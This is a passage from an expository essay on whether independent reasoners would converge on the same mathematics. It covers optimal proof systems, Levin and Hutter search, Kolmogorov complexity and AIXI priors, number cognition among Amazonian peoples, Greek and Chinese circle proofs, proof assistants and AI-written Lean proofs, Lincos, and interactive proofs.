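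An optimal proof system for tautologies exists if the checker receives one bit of advice. Cook and Krajíček (2007) showed this in *Consequences of the Provability of NP ⊆ P/poly*, which introduced proof systems with advice. A proof in their system contains the code of another system and a proof in that system. The other system might accept a formula that isn't a tautology, so the checker receives one bit for that system and proof length, which is 1 if the system proves only tautologies at that length. If the bit is 1, the checker runs the other system and accepts its result. The checker can therefore use proofs from any sound system with little extra work.

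The farmer would still need to get the bits. The obvious way to find the bit for proofs of length n is to try all 2ⁿ strings of that length. The farmer could instead take the keeper's word for it, but that would defeat the purpose of having a proof.

### Searching for the fastest program

Something close to a best algorithm exists for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Leonid Levin's idea was to run all programs at once and stop when one prints a correct solution. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple version. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second step of those left over, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

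Levin's own version gives a program of l bits 2⁻ˡ of the total running time. If such a program finds and checks a solution in t steps, the search takes at most 2ˡ × t steps. The factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so the search is at most a constant factor slower than any such program.

That factor is enormous even for a tiny program. If a 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen typed characters, runs in a microsecond, the search is guaranteed only to finish within 2¹⁰⁰ microseconds, or about 40 quadrillion years.

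Hutter's algorithm reduces the factor to 5 and works for any problem that we can specify exactly, even if solutions are hard to check. It starts with a slow program that solves the problem and divides its time between three tasks:

- It spends 10% listing the proofs of some theory, looking for proofs that another program always gives the same answers and never exceeds a certain time limit.
- It spends 10% calculating those time limits for the input at hand.
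- It spends 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until one run finishes.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the main idea as searching the space of proofs instead of the space of programs. Let p be any program with the required proof, t its time limit on the input, and s the number of steps needed to calculate that limit. Hutter's algorithm then takes at most 5t + ds + c steps, where d and c depend on p but not on the input. The doubling in the third task multiplies the time by at most 4, because the last run may be up to twice as long as it needs to be and the earlier runs together take about as long again. Since the third task gets only 80% of the time, the factor rises from 4 to 5.

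For example, the school method of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ steps. Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. Nobody knows whether any method takes only about n² log n steps. If one does, and has a proof, Hutter's algorithm already comes within a factor of about 5 of its speed on large tables.

The difficulty is the size of c, which Hutter estimates at 40 × 2^(l+1) × l², times an unspecified constant, where l is the length of the proof in bits. If that constant is 1, c is about 10³⁶ for a 100-bit proof and about 10³⁰⁹ for a 1,000-bit proof. A computer running a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶ steps. Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous" and treats his result partly as a warning about how much running time constants can hide.

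### Functions with no fastest program

These results seem to conflict with Manuel Blum's 1967 theorem that some computable functions have no fastest program, even if we ignore large differences in speed. For example, there is a function for which every program can be replaced by a much faster one. If the first program takes T steps on an input, the second takes fewer than log₂ T steps, on all but finitely many inputs. The second program can be replaced by a faster one in the same way, and so on without end.

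Blum's method is to go through a list of all programs and make the function disagree with any that runs too fast. Most of the work of computing the function is checking the first few programs on the list. But the function needs to disagree with each program only once, so we can store the results for the first k programs in a table and skip those programs from then on. Any table can be enlarged to give a faster program. However, no general method can establish that a table is complete, because a program that has not yet run too fast may still do so on a later input.

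Blum's theorem applies to Hutter's algorithm too, so some other program computes such a function much faster. If the theory in which Hutter's algorithm searches for proofs could prove that program correct, the algorithm would find the proof and be slower than the program only by a constant factor on large inputs. The theory therefore has no such proof. The optimality of Hutter's algorithm is compatible with Blum's theorem because it is relative only to programs with a proof of correctness.

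So an algorithm is "fastest" only relative to a theory. A stronger theory might prove the rival correct, but an algorithm that used the stronger theory would have a faster rival too. The farmer loses little, because a farmer who insists on proofs would never have accepted the unproven program.

### The shortest description

Another possible measure is how briefly a language can describe things. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a given universal machine. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of results.

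The choice of universal machine makes only a limited difference to a string's complexity. If U and V are universal machines, some program makes U imitate V, and putting it in front of any program for V gives a program for U. A string's complexity on U is therefore at most its complexity on V plus the length of the imitating program. This is the invariance theorem, and *Law without law* (2017) calls the measure given by a universal machine "optimal" in this sense. The theorem goes further than the agreement between definitions of computation, because it limits how much longer programs get when we change machines.

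But the constant can be larger than the messages, as in this example adapted from Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Let a and b be two lists of 1,000 coin tosses. In the keeper's language, the program 0 prints a, and 1 followed by any ordinary program runs that program. The farmer's language is the same except that 0 prints b.

| String | Shortest program, keeper's language | Shortest program, farmer's language |
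|---|---|---|
| a | 1 bit | about 1,000 bits |
| b | about 1,000 bits | 1 bit |
| a billion other coin tosses | about a billion bits | about a billion bits |

The constant here is about 1,000 bits. This hardly matters for the billion tosses, but the keeper and the farmer will disagree about which of a and b is simpler. If both prefer simpler explanations, they may draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In Müller's original example, the string has a million bits. An ordinary machine fed random bits has about a 1 in 2^1,000,000 chance of printing the string, while the rigged machine has a chance of more than a half.

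The rigged machine is obviously unnatural, and Müller tried to explain exactly why. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one if we put a 1 in front of each program, but the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the rigged one. Müller imagined a random walk among universal machines. Once a machine has read a random bit, it treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would measure how natural the machines are, and rigged machines would have very small shares.

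Müller proved that the walk doesn't settle. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines such that a walk starting at the first has at least a 28% chance of following the chain forever. The walk does settle for some smaller collections of machines, but relabeling the outputs, for instance by swapping 0s and 1s, gives another collection that works equally well. People always have to choose how to encode things in the world as strings, so Müller argues that no other method could completely remove the dependence on the machine.

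### An optimal agent that never learns

The dependence on the choice of machine does limited damage if we only want to predict. Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction gives more weight to shorter programs, and changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000, uses similar weights to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of machine can ruin AIXI's performance.

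Suppose the farmer is an AIXI agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and who has always planted barley. We can choose a machine that gives a weight of about 99% to the hypothesis that the world is normal as long as the farmer plants barley, but that any other crop will bring a reward of 0 forever. No barley harvest counts against this hypothesis, because it predicts the same barley harvests as the normal view of the world. Any other crop has an expected reward below 0.01, so the farmer will keep planting barley as long as its expected reward is above 0.01, even if wheat would bring nearly 1.

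The machine doesn't need to be very strange. Leike and Hutter estimate that it needs only 7 extra bits to run an ordinary program. An ordinary machine can also imitate it with a short program if the rule for planting is simple. So the agent may never recover even when the constants in the invariance theorem are small in both directions. If we required a machine that is easy to imitate from some reference machine, we would still have to choose the reference machine.

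*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a choice of weights that keeps AIXItl, a computable version of the agent, from acting at all. Forcing the agent to explore can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. The farmer would then eventually try wheat, but this would be a disaster if the hypothesis about barley were correct. Leike and Hutter warn that some exploring agents must take actions they expect to be extremely harmful.

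### No notation suits every subject

Useful notations do something similar to contrived-looking languages that have a private one-bit name for a favourite string. Gwern, in *On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages*, argues that a notation is powerful because it gives short expressions to what people in a field often need, which makes other things longer to express. There are only 1,024 ten-bit strings, so at most 1,024 messages can be expressed in ten bits. Regular expressions, a notation for searching text, can describe a complicated pattern in a few characters but are useless for most other programming.

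If this is right, Leibniz's universal characteristic could not have been both general and powerful. Gwern points out that designed languages such as Lojban have not made their speakers noticeably more rational, while specialised notations in chemistry and computing have been very valuable. This is a historical judgement rather than a controlled comparison, and people who learn Lojban are not a random sample.

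The argument is also consistent with some notations being better for everyone in practice. All languages are equally good on average only if every possible message counts equally, and nobody wants to send most of them. People who need to multiply are better off with Arabic numerals than Roman ones, as Gwern agrees. The keeper and the farmer both need to discuss quantities of water, so they might independently arrive at similar notations for numbers, even if each had notations for gates or soil that the other had no use for.

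### Many systems tie

The usual systems of logic have proofs of roughly similar length. A Frege system is the textbook kind of proof system for tautologies, with a few axiom patterns and rules such as modus ponens. Cook and Reckhow showed that any two Frege systems simulate each other. If they use the same connectives, we can derive each rule of one system in the other and replace every use of the rule with that derivation, which lengthens proofs only by a constant factor.

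Pudlák reports a similar pattern for first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some" in which logicians state PA and ZFC. The most common systems can simulate each other, even though they look very different. The main exceptions are systems without the cut rule, which lets a proof use a lemma. Without this rule, proofs can be longer by more than any fixed number of repeated exponentials. Pudlák is surprised that there are essentially only two groups and asks whether a theorem could explain this.

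Universal searches are also equally fast up to a constant factor. The simple search that alternates between programs is slower than any more refined search by at most such a factor, because the refined search is one of the programs it runs. Similarly, the shortest descriptions of an object on two universal machines differ in length by at most a constant, since each machine can simulate the other.

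A tie means little if the standard is too easy to meet. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every possible environment and better in one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but he and Leike later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal if we allow all computable environments. This is because, for any two policies that act differently at some point, some environment rewards the first from then on and punishes the second. The standard for proof systems is much stricter, since systems without the cut rule fail it.

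If the keeper and the farmer have different Frege systems, a program can translate their proofs about the first thousand steps of the gate program from one system to the other, making the proofs only modestly longer. It therefore matters little whose system they use.

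## Have human cultures and their proof software converged?

Frege systems are easy to translate into one another, but their designers had all studied the same logic. Agreement within one tradition is poor evidence against the objection that mathematics depends on culture. So far, we can test that objection only against the human record, which includes peoples with hardly any number words and others who developed mathematics with little or no contact with Europe.

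### Counting without number words

The Pirahã, a few hundred hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, seem to have no words for exact numbers. The psychologist Peter Gordon reported in 2004 that their only number words meant roughly one, roughly two and many. Seven adults took part in his experiments, though most of the data came from four men. In one task he laid out a row of up to ten batteries and asked them to lay out a matching row. In another, he put nuts into a can, took them out one at a time, and kept asking whether any were left. The participants were accurate up to two or three objects. With larger groups they made more and more mistakes, but their answers were about right on average, and the size of their errors grew in proportion to the size of the group.

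In a study published in 2008, Michael Frank and three colleagues asked Pirahã speakers to describe a growing group of objects, and then a group that shrank from ten. As the group shrank, speakers used the supposed word for "one" while several objects remained, so the word probably means something like "few".

They also gave 14 adults tasks that involved matching spools of thread with the same number of balloons. The adults made almost no mistakes, even with ten spools, when they could put a balloon next to each one. They did worse when the balloons had to go in a line at right angles to the spools, or when the experimenter hid the spools first. Frank's team concluded that the Pirahã understand exact matches, and that number words are a technology for remembering quantities and comparing them across time and space.

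In 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora repeated the simplest matching task in another village and got results closer to Gordon's. People could not reliably match more than three objects, even when the objects were side by side. Everett and Madora attribute the difference to Madora's earlier teaching of newly invented number words in the village where Frank's team worked. If so, a little teaching may have changed the result.

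The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, have number words up to about five, but the word for five means something like "a handful" and speakers also use it for six to nine. In 2004, Pierre Pica and colleagues compared 55 Mundurukú speakers with 10 French speakers. The Mundurukú were nearly as good as the French at judging which of two clouds of 20 to 80 dots was larger. They could also judge whether two groups of dots put into a can added up to more than a third group. But they had trouble with exact subtraction. When up to eight dots went into the can and some came out, leaving two at most, they made more mistakes as the starting number increased.

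These studies are better evidence of how people keep track of numbers than of which arithmetic they accept. We can compare two collections by pairing off their members, but a word or a notch on a stick lets us record a number and compare it with another collection later. The Pirahã in Frank's study could pair objects without number words, whereas Everett and Madora's results suggest that even pairing takes practice. But nobody in any of these studies had a rival arithmetic. A man who puts down seven balloons for eight hidden spools would correct himself if he saw the spools, so he hasn't adopted a rule that seven equals eight.

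The Pirahã differ from the experimenters in many ways besides vocabulary, so their lack of number words may not be the cause. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported on four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language. They had jobs and handled money, but they also often failed to match groups of more than three, so living in a culture that counts was apparently not enough for them to match larger groups reliably.

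The Pirahã hunt, fish and raise children without arithmetic. This is a problem for the view that capable reasoners always have arithmetic, but less of one for the claim that those who do arithmetic agree.

### Two proofs about the circle

Archimedes, in the third century BC, and Liu Hui, in AD 263, both proved that a circle's area is half its circumference times its radius, but their proofs differ in a way that would matter to a strict checker.

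Archimedes compared the area of a circle with that of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are as long as the circle's circumference and radius. If the circle were larger than the triangle, we could draw a polygon inside the circle with enough sides that it too was larger than the triangle. But the polygon's area is half its perimeter times the distance from the centre to a side. Its perimeter is less than the circumference and that distance is less than the radius, so the polygon must be smaller than the triangle, which is a contradiction. A polygon drawn around the circle shows in the same way that the circle isn't smaller than the triangle.

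Liu Hui started with a hexagon inscribed in a circle and kept doubling the number of sides. Each new polygon's area is exactly half the previous polygon's perimeter times the circle's radius. As the sides get shorter, the polygon misses less of the circle. Liu Hui concluded that when the sides can't be cut any further, the polygon coincides with the circle, so the circle's area is half its circumference times its radius.

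A Greek geometer could have objected that the doubling never ends. Archimedes avoided this problem by never claiming that a polygon becomes a circle. He and Liu Hui also both used polygons to estimate π. Archimedes, using 96 sides, put it between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7, and Liu Hui, using 192, put it between 3.1410 and 3.1428. Both ranges contain π.

The historian Reviel Netz traces the Greek style of proof to two tools, diagrams with lettered points and a small stock of fixed phrases. A small, scattered group of authors used them to write arguments meant to leave an opponent no reply, in a society that valued public debate. Liu Hui wrote a commentary on *The Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, a collection of 246 problems about such things as fields, grain and taxes, with procedures for solving them. Karine Chemla argues that he did write proofs, although earlier historians often described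 Chinese mathematics as recipes without them. In her account, he wanted to show why a procedure works and which basic operations it shares with others.

One of her examples is adding fractions. To add 2/3 and 4/5, we multiply the denominators to get 15, then adjust the numerators to 10 and 12. Liu Hui called these steps "equalising" and "homogenising". He pointed out the same two steps in solving simultaneous equations, where we multiply the equations until one unknown has the same coefficient in both, then subtract. Euclid doesn't look for this kind of similarity between calculations in the *Elements*. A Greek reader might have found Liu Hui's proofs loose, and a Chinese official might have seen little use for Euclid's work, but neither would have had to reject the other's calculations.

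### Bloor's alternative mathematics

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor made the strongest case that mathematics itself can vary. He wanted sociologists to explain true beliefs by the same kinds of causes as false ones, and mathematical beliefs were the hardest to explain this way. He argued that we fail to see alternatives to our mathematics because we classify them as errors or as primitive versions of it.

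Many Greek writers, for instance, denied that one is a number, because they took a number to be a collection of units and one to be the unit that collections are made of. Bloor also discusses the proof that √2 is irrational. If a fraction p/q in its lowest terms equalled √2, then p² would be 2q². That makes p even, which makes q even, so the fraction wasn't in its lowest terms. We conclude that √2 is an irrational number, whereas the Greeks concluded that no number measures the diagonal of a square whose side is one. Bloor thinks the proof doesn't establish either conclusion by itself, because what it proves depends on assumptions about what numbers are. His other cases include seventeenth-century mathematicians who calculated with infinitesimals that their successors considered illegitimate.

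These differences concern which things people call numbers and what they require of a proof. The Greeks who denied that one is a number still thought that one and one make two. Both sides of the disagreement about √2 accept the only arithmetical claim in it, that no positive whole numbers p and q satisfy p² = 2q².

Bloor's claim could still be confirmed, though he might reply that we can describe any disagreement as a difference in concepts. We would need to find people who count the same pebbles as we do, combine them in the same way, and consistently get a different total that they still defend after checking. People who accepted a pair of positive whole numbers as a solution to p² = 2q² would also confirm it. Bloor gives no such example. His examples support the weaker view that culture influences which concepts people have and which arguments persuade them, much as in Hamkins's imaginary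 history of the calculus.

### How much did cultures copy?

Today's mathematicians agree almost everywhere, but they learned from related textbooks. Matteo Ricci and Xu Guangqi published a Chinese translation of the first six books of Euclid in 1607, and European mathematics later spread through schools around the world. Agreement since then is weak evidence that independent reasoners converge.

The ancient cases are better evidence of independent convergence, though not perfect. Greek astronomers used Babylonian records and number notation. Goods travelled between China and the Roman Empire, so ideas could have too. But historians have found no sign that Liu Hui knew Archimedes's proof, and the two men's proofs are different enough to make copying unlikely.

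The best case of convergence is the Maya, whose ancestors had been separated from the peoples of Europe and Asia for more than ten thousand years. They wrote numbers with dots, bars and a sign for zero, using place values based mostly on 20. They had a ritual calendar of 260 days and a separate calendar of 365 days. The two return to the same combination after 18,980 days, the smallest number that both 260 and 365 divide. In the Maya count of days, where the places are worth 1, 20, 360 and 7,200, this is 2.12.13.0. That equals 2 × 7,200 + 12 × 360 + 13 × 20 = 18,980, the same answer as ours.

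Contact can't explain this agreement, and the notation is clearly different. But no Maya proofs survive, so we can compare only results. The Maya also had human brains, with the same rough sense of quantity that Pica's team found in the Amazon and in France. We can therefore use the human record to test whether culture alone changes arithmetic, but not whether a mind with a different origin would arrive at the same arithmetic.

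### Five languages for checked proofs

The people who write proof assistants, programs for writing and checking formal proofs, know the same mathematics and still disagree about how to write it down. Five of the best-known systems have three kinds of foundation:

| System | Foundation | Usual logic |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | dependent type theory | classical |
| Rocq (called Coq until 2025) | dependent type theory | intuitionistic, unless the user adds excluded middle |
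| Isabelle/HOL | simple type theory | classical |
| Mizar | Tarski–Grothendieck set theory | classical |
| Metamath | ZFC, in its main library | classical |

In set theory everything is a set, and we can ask whether any object is a member of any other. In the usual construction of the natural numbers, 2 is a member of 3. In type theory every expression has a type, such as "natural number" or "function", and Lean rejects "2 is a member of 3" as meaningless. In a dependent type theory, a type can also depend on a value, as the type of lists with exactly n entries depends on n. Proofs are expressions too, and a proof's type is the statement it proves, as in the match between programs and proofs in typed lambda calculus.

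We can see the difference in the theorem that there is always a larger prime. In Lean we can state it like this:

`theorem larger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p`

In Metamath it looks like this:

`|- ( N e. NN -> E. p e. Prime N < p )`

Here `E.` stands for "there exists", `e.` for "is a member of" and `->` for "implies". In the Lean version, `(n : ℕ)` fixes the type of n before the statement begins, while in Metamath membership in the set of numbers is a condition inside the statement. The two theorems also differ slightly because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and Metamath's `NN` starts at 1.

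The systems also differ in strength. Isabelle/HOL is weaker than ZFC. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's theory is about as strong as ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, and Mizar's axioms imply that there are arbitrarily large ones. This rarely matters, because few theorems need more than ZFC.

Sometimes the libraries seem to contradict each other. In Lean's main library, 1/0 equals 0, because every function must give some value and 0 was a convenient choice. In Metamath's main library, one can prove that 1/0 is the empty set, which isn't a number. These results reflect different conventions for a case that mathematicians normally leave undefined, not a disagreement about division. Theorems about dividing by anything other than 0 are the same in both libraries.

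### Translating proofs

Logical frameworks are languages for describing other proof systems. Researchers in France developed one called Dedukti. To translate a proof with it, we first write down the symbols and rules of the source system. Each proof in that system then becomes an expression that Dedukti can check. Next, we try to remove any features that the proof uses but the target system lacks. If that works, we can write the proof out in the target system, whose own checker tests it again, so users don't have to trust the translator.

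In 2018 François Thiré used this method on a proof of Fermat's little theorem (if p is prime, p divides aᵖ − a) and the arithmetic it depends on. The proof was written in Matita, a relative of Rocq with a rich type theory, but it needed only a slightly extended simple type theory. Thiré could therefore export it to Rocq and to a format that several systems similar to Isabelle/HOL can read.

Proofs that use special features of their system are harder to translate. Lean and Rocq can confirm that 2 + 2 = 4 by calculating both sides, with no written steps. A system without this feature needs a line for each step of the calculation, so a proof with long calculations may become too long to use. Some classical proofs also can't be turned into intuitionistic proofs of the same statement, although users can add excluded middle to Rocq as an axiom.

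Definitions cause a more ordinary problem. The translated proof brings its own definition of the natural numbers, and the target library already has one. The two versions behave identically, but the checker treats them as unrelated until somebody proves that they match. Proving this takes much more work for real numbers or algebraic structures, which libraries often define differently. Automatic translations also tend to be unreadable, so people seldom build on them.

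### Why so much is now written in Lean

In 2025 and 2026, companies published most of their best-known machine-written proofs in Lean. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, write that AI agents were indispensable to the formalisation of the prime number theorem, finished in 2025, and of results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the company's agents produced the first complete machine-checked proof of that theorem in August 2026, writing 13 million lines in 11 days.

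The largest case is the classification of finite simple groups, from which all other finite groups, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, are built. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) states the theorem in Lean, but in place of a proof it uses an axiom that proves any statement. In October 2026 the start-up Axiom announced a full proof in Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that they found a problem in a published argument for one of the theorems involved and had to prove that theorem another way.

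OpenAI chose Lean as well. On October 6, 2026, it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day after a sign error was found, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI also used Lean to formalise the proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it released in August.

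Lean's advantages may not fully explain this, because other systems share some of them. Lean's type theory suits modern algebra, its users reason classically as most mathematicians do, and programmers have written its checker several times in different languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. But Rocq has a similar type theory, and Metamath is so simple that people have written more than a dozen checkers for it.

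Other systems had also been used successfully for large projects. In 2012 Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a six-year formalisation of the odd order theorem, an essential part of the classification, in what is now Rocq. Axiom still wrote its complete proof in Lean, which meant formalising that theorem again, so something besides the quality of the two languages probably decided its choice.

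The most likely explanation is Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. A large community builds it and keeps it consistent, so a project can start from definitions that fit together. Anthropic's proof builds on it. The Lean project also runs a leaderboard for AI systems and prefers problems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, which gives developers a reason to train their models on Lean. Better models then write more Lean. Axiom presents several of its later projects as foundations for others, including its formalization of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned the work's 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of code.

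Some results now exist only in Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, on November 20, 2026. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional proof. The organisation that develops Lean checked the code and declared "full confidence" in it the next day. Anyone who wants to build on that proof has to use Lean or translate it.

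A proof system can spread without being the best if each new user makes it more attractive to others. To show that Lean is better in itself, one would have to test the same agents on the same theorems in several systems, with equally good libraries and equal training in each. Lean's spread also isn't convergence between independent reasoners, because the models learned it from people. Its spread would still help the keeper and the farmer, who need a common checker more than the best one.

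### Cheap translation and more languages

The advantage of a large library may not last. Anthropic's agents wrote a proof more than five times the size of Mathlib, producing a Mathlib's worth of lines about every two days. Line counts overstate the agents' work, because Mathlib's authors write compact definitions for others to reuse, while about 7% of the proof's lines (not counting boilerplate) came from failed attempts. Even so, rebuilding a library in another system no longer has to take years.

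The programmer Armin Ronacher makes a similar argument about ordinary software in *A Language For Agents* (2026). He used to expect existing code to keep today's programming languages in place, because AI coding agents have learned from it. He now expects more new languages. If a language lacks a library, an agent can port one from another language. For instance, when he needed an Ethernet driver in JavaScript, he found it easier to have an agent rewrite one than to connect his program to the existing versions in Rust, C or Go.

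He also thinks older languages suit people who dislike typing. Many let programmers leave out the types of expressions, which saves keystrokes but makes code harder for both agents and people to understand. A language for agents could spell everything out and make each definition easy to find with a plain text search.

His evidence comes mostly from his own work, and part of it weighs against his view. He now often uses JavaScript where he would once have used Python, because agents do better with TypeScript, the typed version of JavaScript. If most programmers did the same, people could write most of their code in fewer languages even as the total number of languages grew. But his argument about porting is stronger for proofs than for drivers. A ported driver can fail in ways that no test reveals, whereas the new system's checker will reject a faulty proof, provided that the theorem's statement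 was ported correctly.

Even if everyone used a single language, they would still have to choose which mathematics to write in it. Barkeshli and colleagues describe human mathematics as a thin ribbon within everything that follows from the axioms. Most of the rest is worthless. For example, if we start with ten theorems and keep joining the latest ones in pairs with "and", we have about 10³² after five rounds and have learned nothing. They compare the history of mathematics to evolution, where natural laws limit what can happen but chance events decide much of what does.

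The number theorist Akshay Venkatesh thinks human psychology decides some of it too. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, he quotes the early twentieth-century American mathematician Edward Huntington, who noted that axioms determine the answer to a question but not whether anyone asks it. Huntington and his colleagues published at least four different sets of axioms for groups between 1902 and 1905. Decades later, William McCune used a program to prove that a single equation is enough to define groups. Venkatesh says he could never use that equation in a course, because people can't see what it has to do with groups.

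He also compares his own solution to a competition problem with one by AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind that writes proofs in Lean. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same once n is large enough. For a = 2 and b = 3, the divisor is 35 when n is 5 but 1 when n is 6, so this pair fails.

Venkatesh usually looks at remainders after division by a prime number. With a prime, one can add, multiply and divide remainders much like ordinary numbers, so he can reuse what he learned at school. AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by ab + 1, which usually isn't prime. This number divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a for infinitely many n. If the greatest common divisor eventually stops changing, ab + 1 must therefore divide both for every large n. But for some of those n, aⁿ and bⁿ both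 leave a remainder of 1, so ab + 1 must divide both b + 1 and a + 1. Unless a and b are both 1, ab + 1 is larger than at least one of these and can't divide it.

Venkatesh suspects that mathematicians value arithmetic with primes partly because it suits human memory and schooling, and he sees no reason it should suit a machine in the same way.

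## Can agents with no common language build one?

The researchers who translate proofs from Matita to Rocq can read both languages, but nobody can read both the keeper's language and the farmer's. The two would have to work out a translation from their messages alone. They could send a self-explanatory textbook, or exchange messages and keep whatever gets results.

### A textbook for strangers

Freudenthal, a Dutch mathematician, designed Lincos (short for *lingua cosmica*) as a textbook for readers on another planet who share no language with us. A reply might take decades, so the recipient can't ask questions, and the message has to start with its own dictionary. Minsky supported the plan because he expected any recipient to know arithmetic already.

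Freudenthal starts with numbers. Three pulses stand for three, and the recipient has to guess that the number of pulses matters, not their rhythm. He then introduces comparisons such as "· · · · · > · · ·". The ">" is a new waveform with a longer pause on either side, so that the recipient won't take the whole pattern for a single sign.

To teach equality, Freudenthal sends a long list of messages like "· · = · ·", with the same number on both sides. He expects the recipient to find the meaning obvious, but "divides" and "is no larger than" fit just as well, because every number divides itself and is no larger than itself. Sending true equations such as 2 + 3 = 5 wouldn't rule out either reading, because 5 divides 5 and is no larger than 5. The recipient has to notice that messages like "2 = 4" never arrive, and guess that this is because they are false.

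Lincos then covers the rest of arithmetic, logic and set theory, where examples can again fit more than one meaning. If every example of the sign for "if" joined two true statements, the sign could mean "and". To teach the second as a unit of time, Freudenthal sends pulses of different lengths, each followed by the word "Sec" and a number proportional to the length. A longer pulse also carries more energy, so the recipient might think "Sec" is a unit of energy.

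The lessons about behaviour use arithmetic as a topic of conversation between two speakers, represented by the new signs Ha and Hb. Ha asks for the x such that 4x = 10, and Hb answers 10/4. Ha replies "Mal", which means bad, because the answer is correct but not in lowest terms. Hb tries 1/4 and gets "Mal" again, then tries 5/2 and gets "Ben", which means good. The recipient has to guess that Ha and Hb are individuals, that Ha wants something, and that "Ben" expresses approval, although these exchanges would also fit if "Ben" meant "correct and in lowest terms".

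Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas beamed a message based on Lincos at nearby stars in 1999 and again in 2003, but it is still on its way. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), the computer scientists Juba and Sudan object that Freudenthal expects to succeed only with a "humanlike" recipient, which assumes a lot about the recipient. It has to find the same generalisations obvious as we do, and nobody knows how many examples it would need. Juba and Sudan would have liked to analyse Lincos rigorously but didn't think they could.

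### Helpful Alice and universal Bob

Juba and Sudan start instead from what a conversation is for. Bob is a program that wants the answer to a hard yes-or-no question and has only polynomial time to find it. Alice can answer such questions, but Bob doesn't know her language. They define two terms:

- Alice is *helpful* if some other program with polynomial time could get the right answer from her to any question, with a probability of at least 2/3, whatever messages she had received before.
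- Bob is *universal* if he gets the right answers from every helpful Alice in polynomial time, and if no Alice at all, helpful or not, can make him answer wrongly more than a third of the time.

The condition about earlier messages excludes an Alice who secretly tosses a coin before each answer and reverses the answer if the coin lands heads. Someone who saw the coin could learn a lot from her, but Bob couldn't. The condition also excludes an Alice who permanently stops talking after one badly phrased question.

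A universal Bob exists for the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. Suppose the gate program has 100 bits of memory and takes no input from outside. To find out whether it ever opens both gates, we can run it and count the steps. Its memory has only 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so after that many steps it must have begun repeating itself, and if it hasn't opened both gates by then, it never will. This needs only about 200 bits of memory, but at a billion steps per second it could take 40 trillion years. The general version of this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is in PSPACE and we can quickly rewrite any other PSPACE problem as an instance of it.

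### How to check an answer you couldn't find

Bob relies on interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover convinces a much weaker checker of a claim by answering questions that the checker picks at random. For example, suppose Alice claims that 3x + xy + 2y adds up to 12 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. The four values are really 0, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 11. Bob can catch her without adding up all four:

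1. He asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The correct formula is 7x + 2, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. To match her claim, Alice has to send a false formula, such as 8x + 2.
2. He picks a random value for x between 1 and a million, say 5. Alice's formula gives 42.
3. He puts x = 5 into the original expression, which becomes 15 + 7y. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 37, so Alice's formula was false.

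Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at most one of the million numbers could have let her pass Bob's check. This method is hardly worth using for two variables, but with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ values to add up. Bob can instead deal with one variable at a time and evaluate the original expression only once, at the end.

Carsten Lund and three colleagues developed this method, and Adi Shamir extended it to every problem in PSPACE. Problems outside PSPACE don't have interactive proofs.

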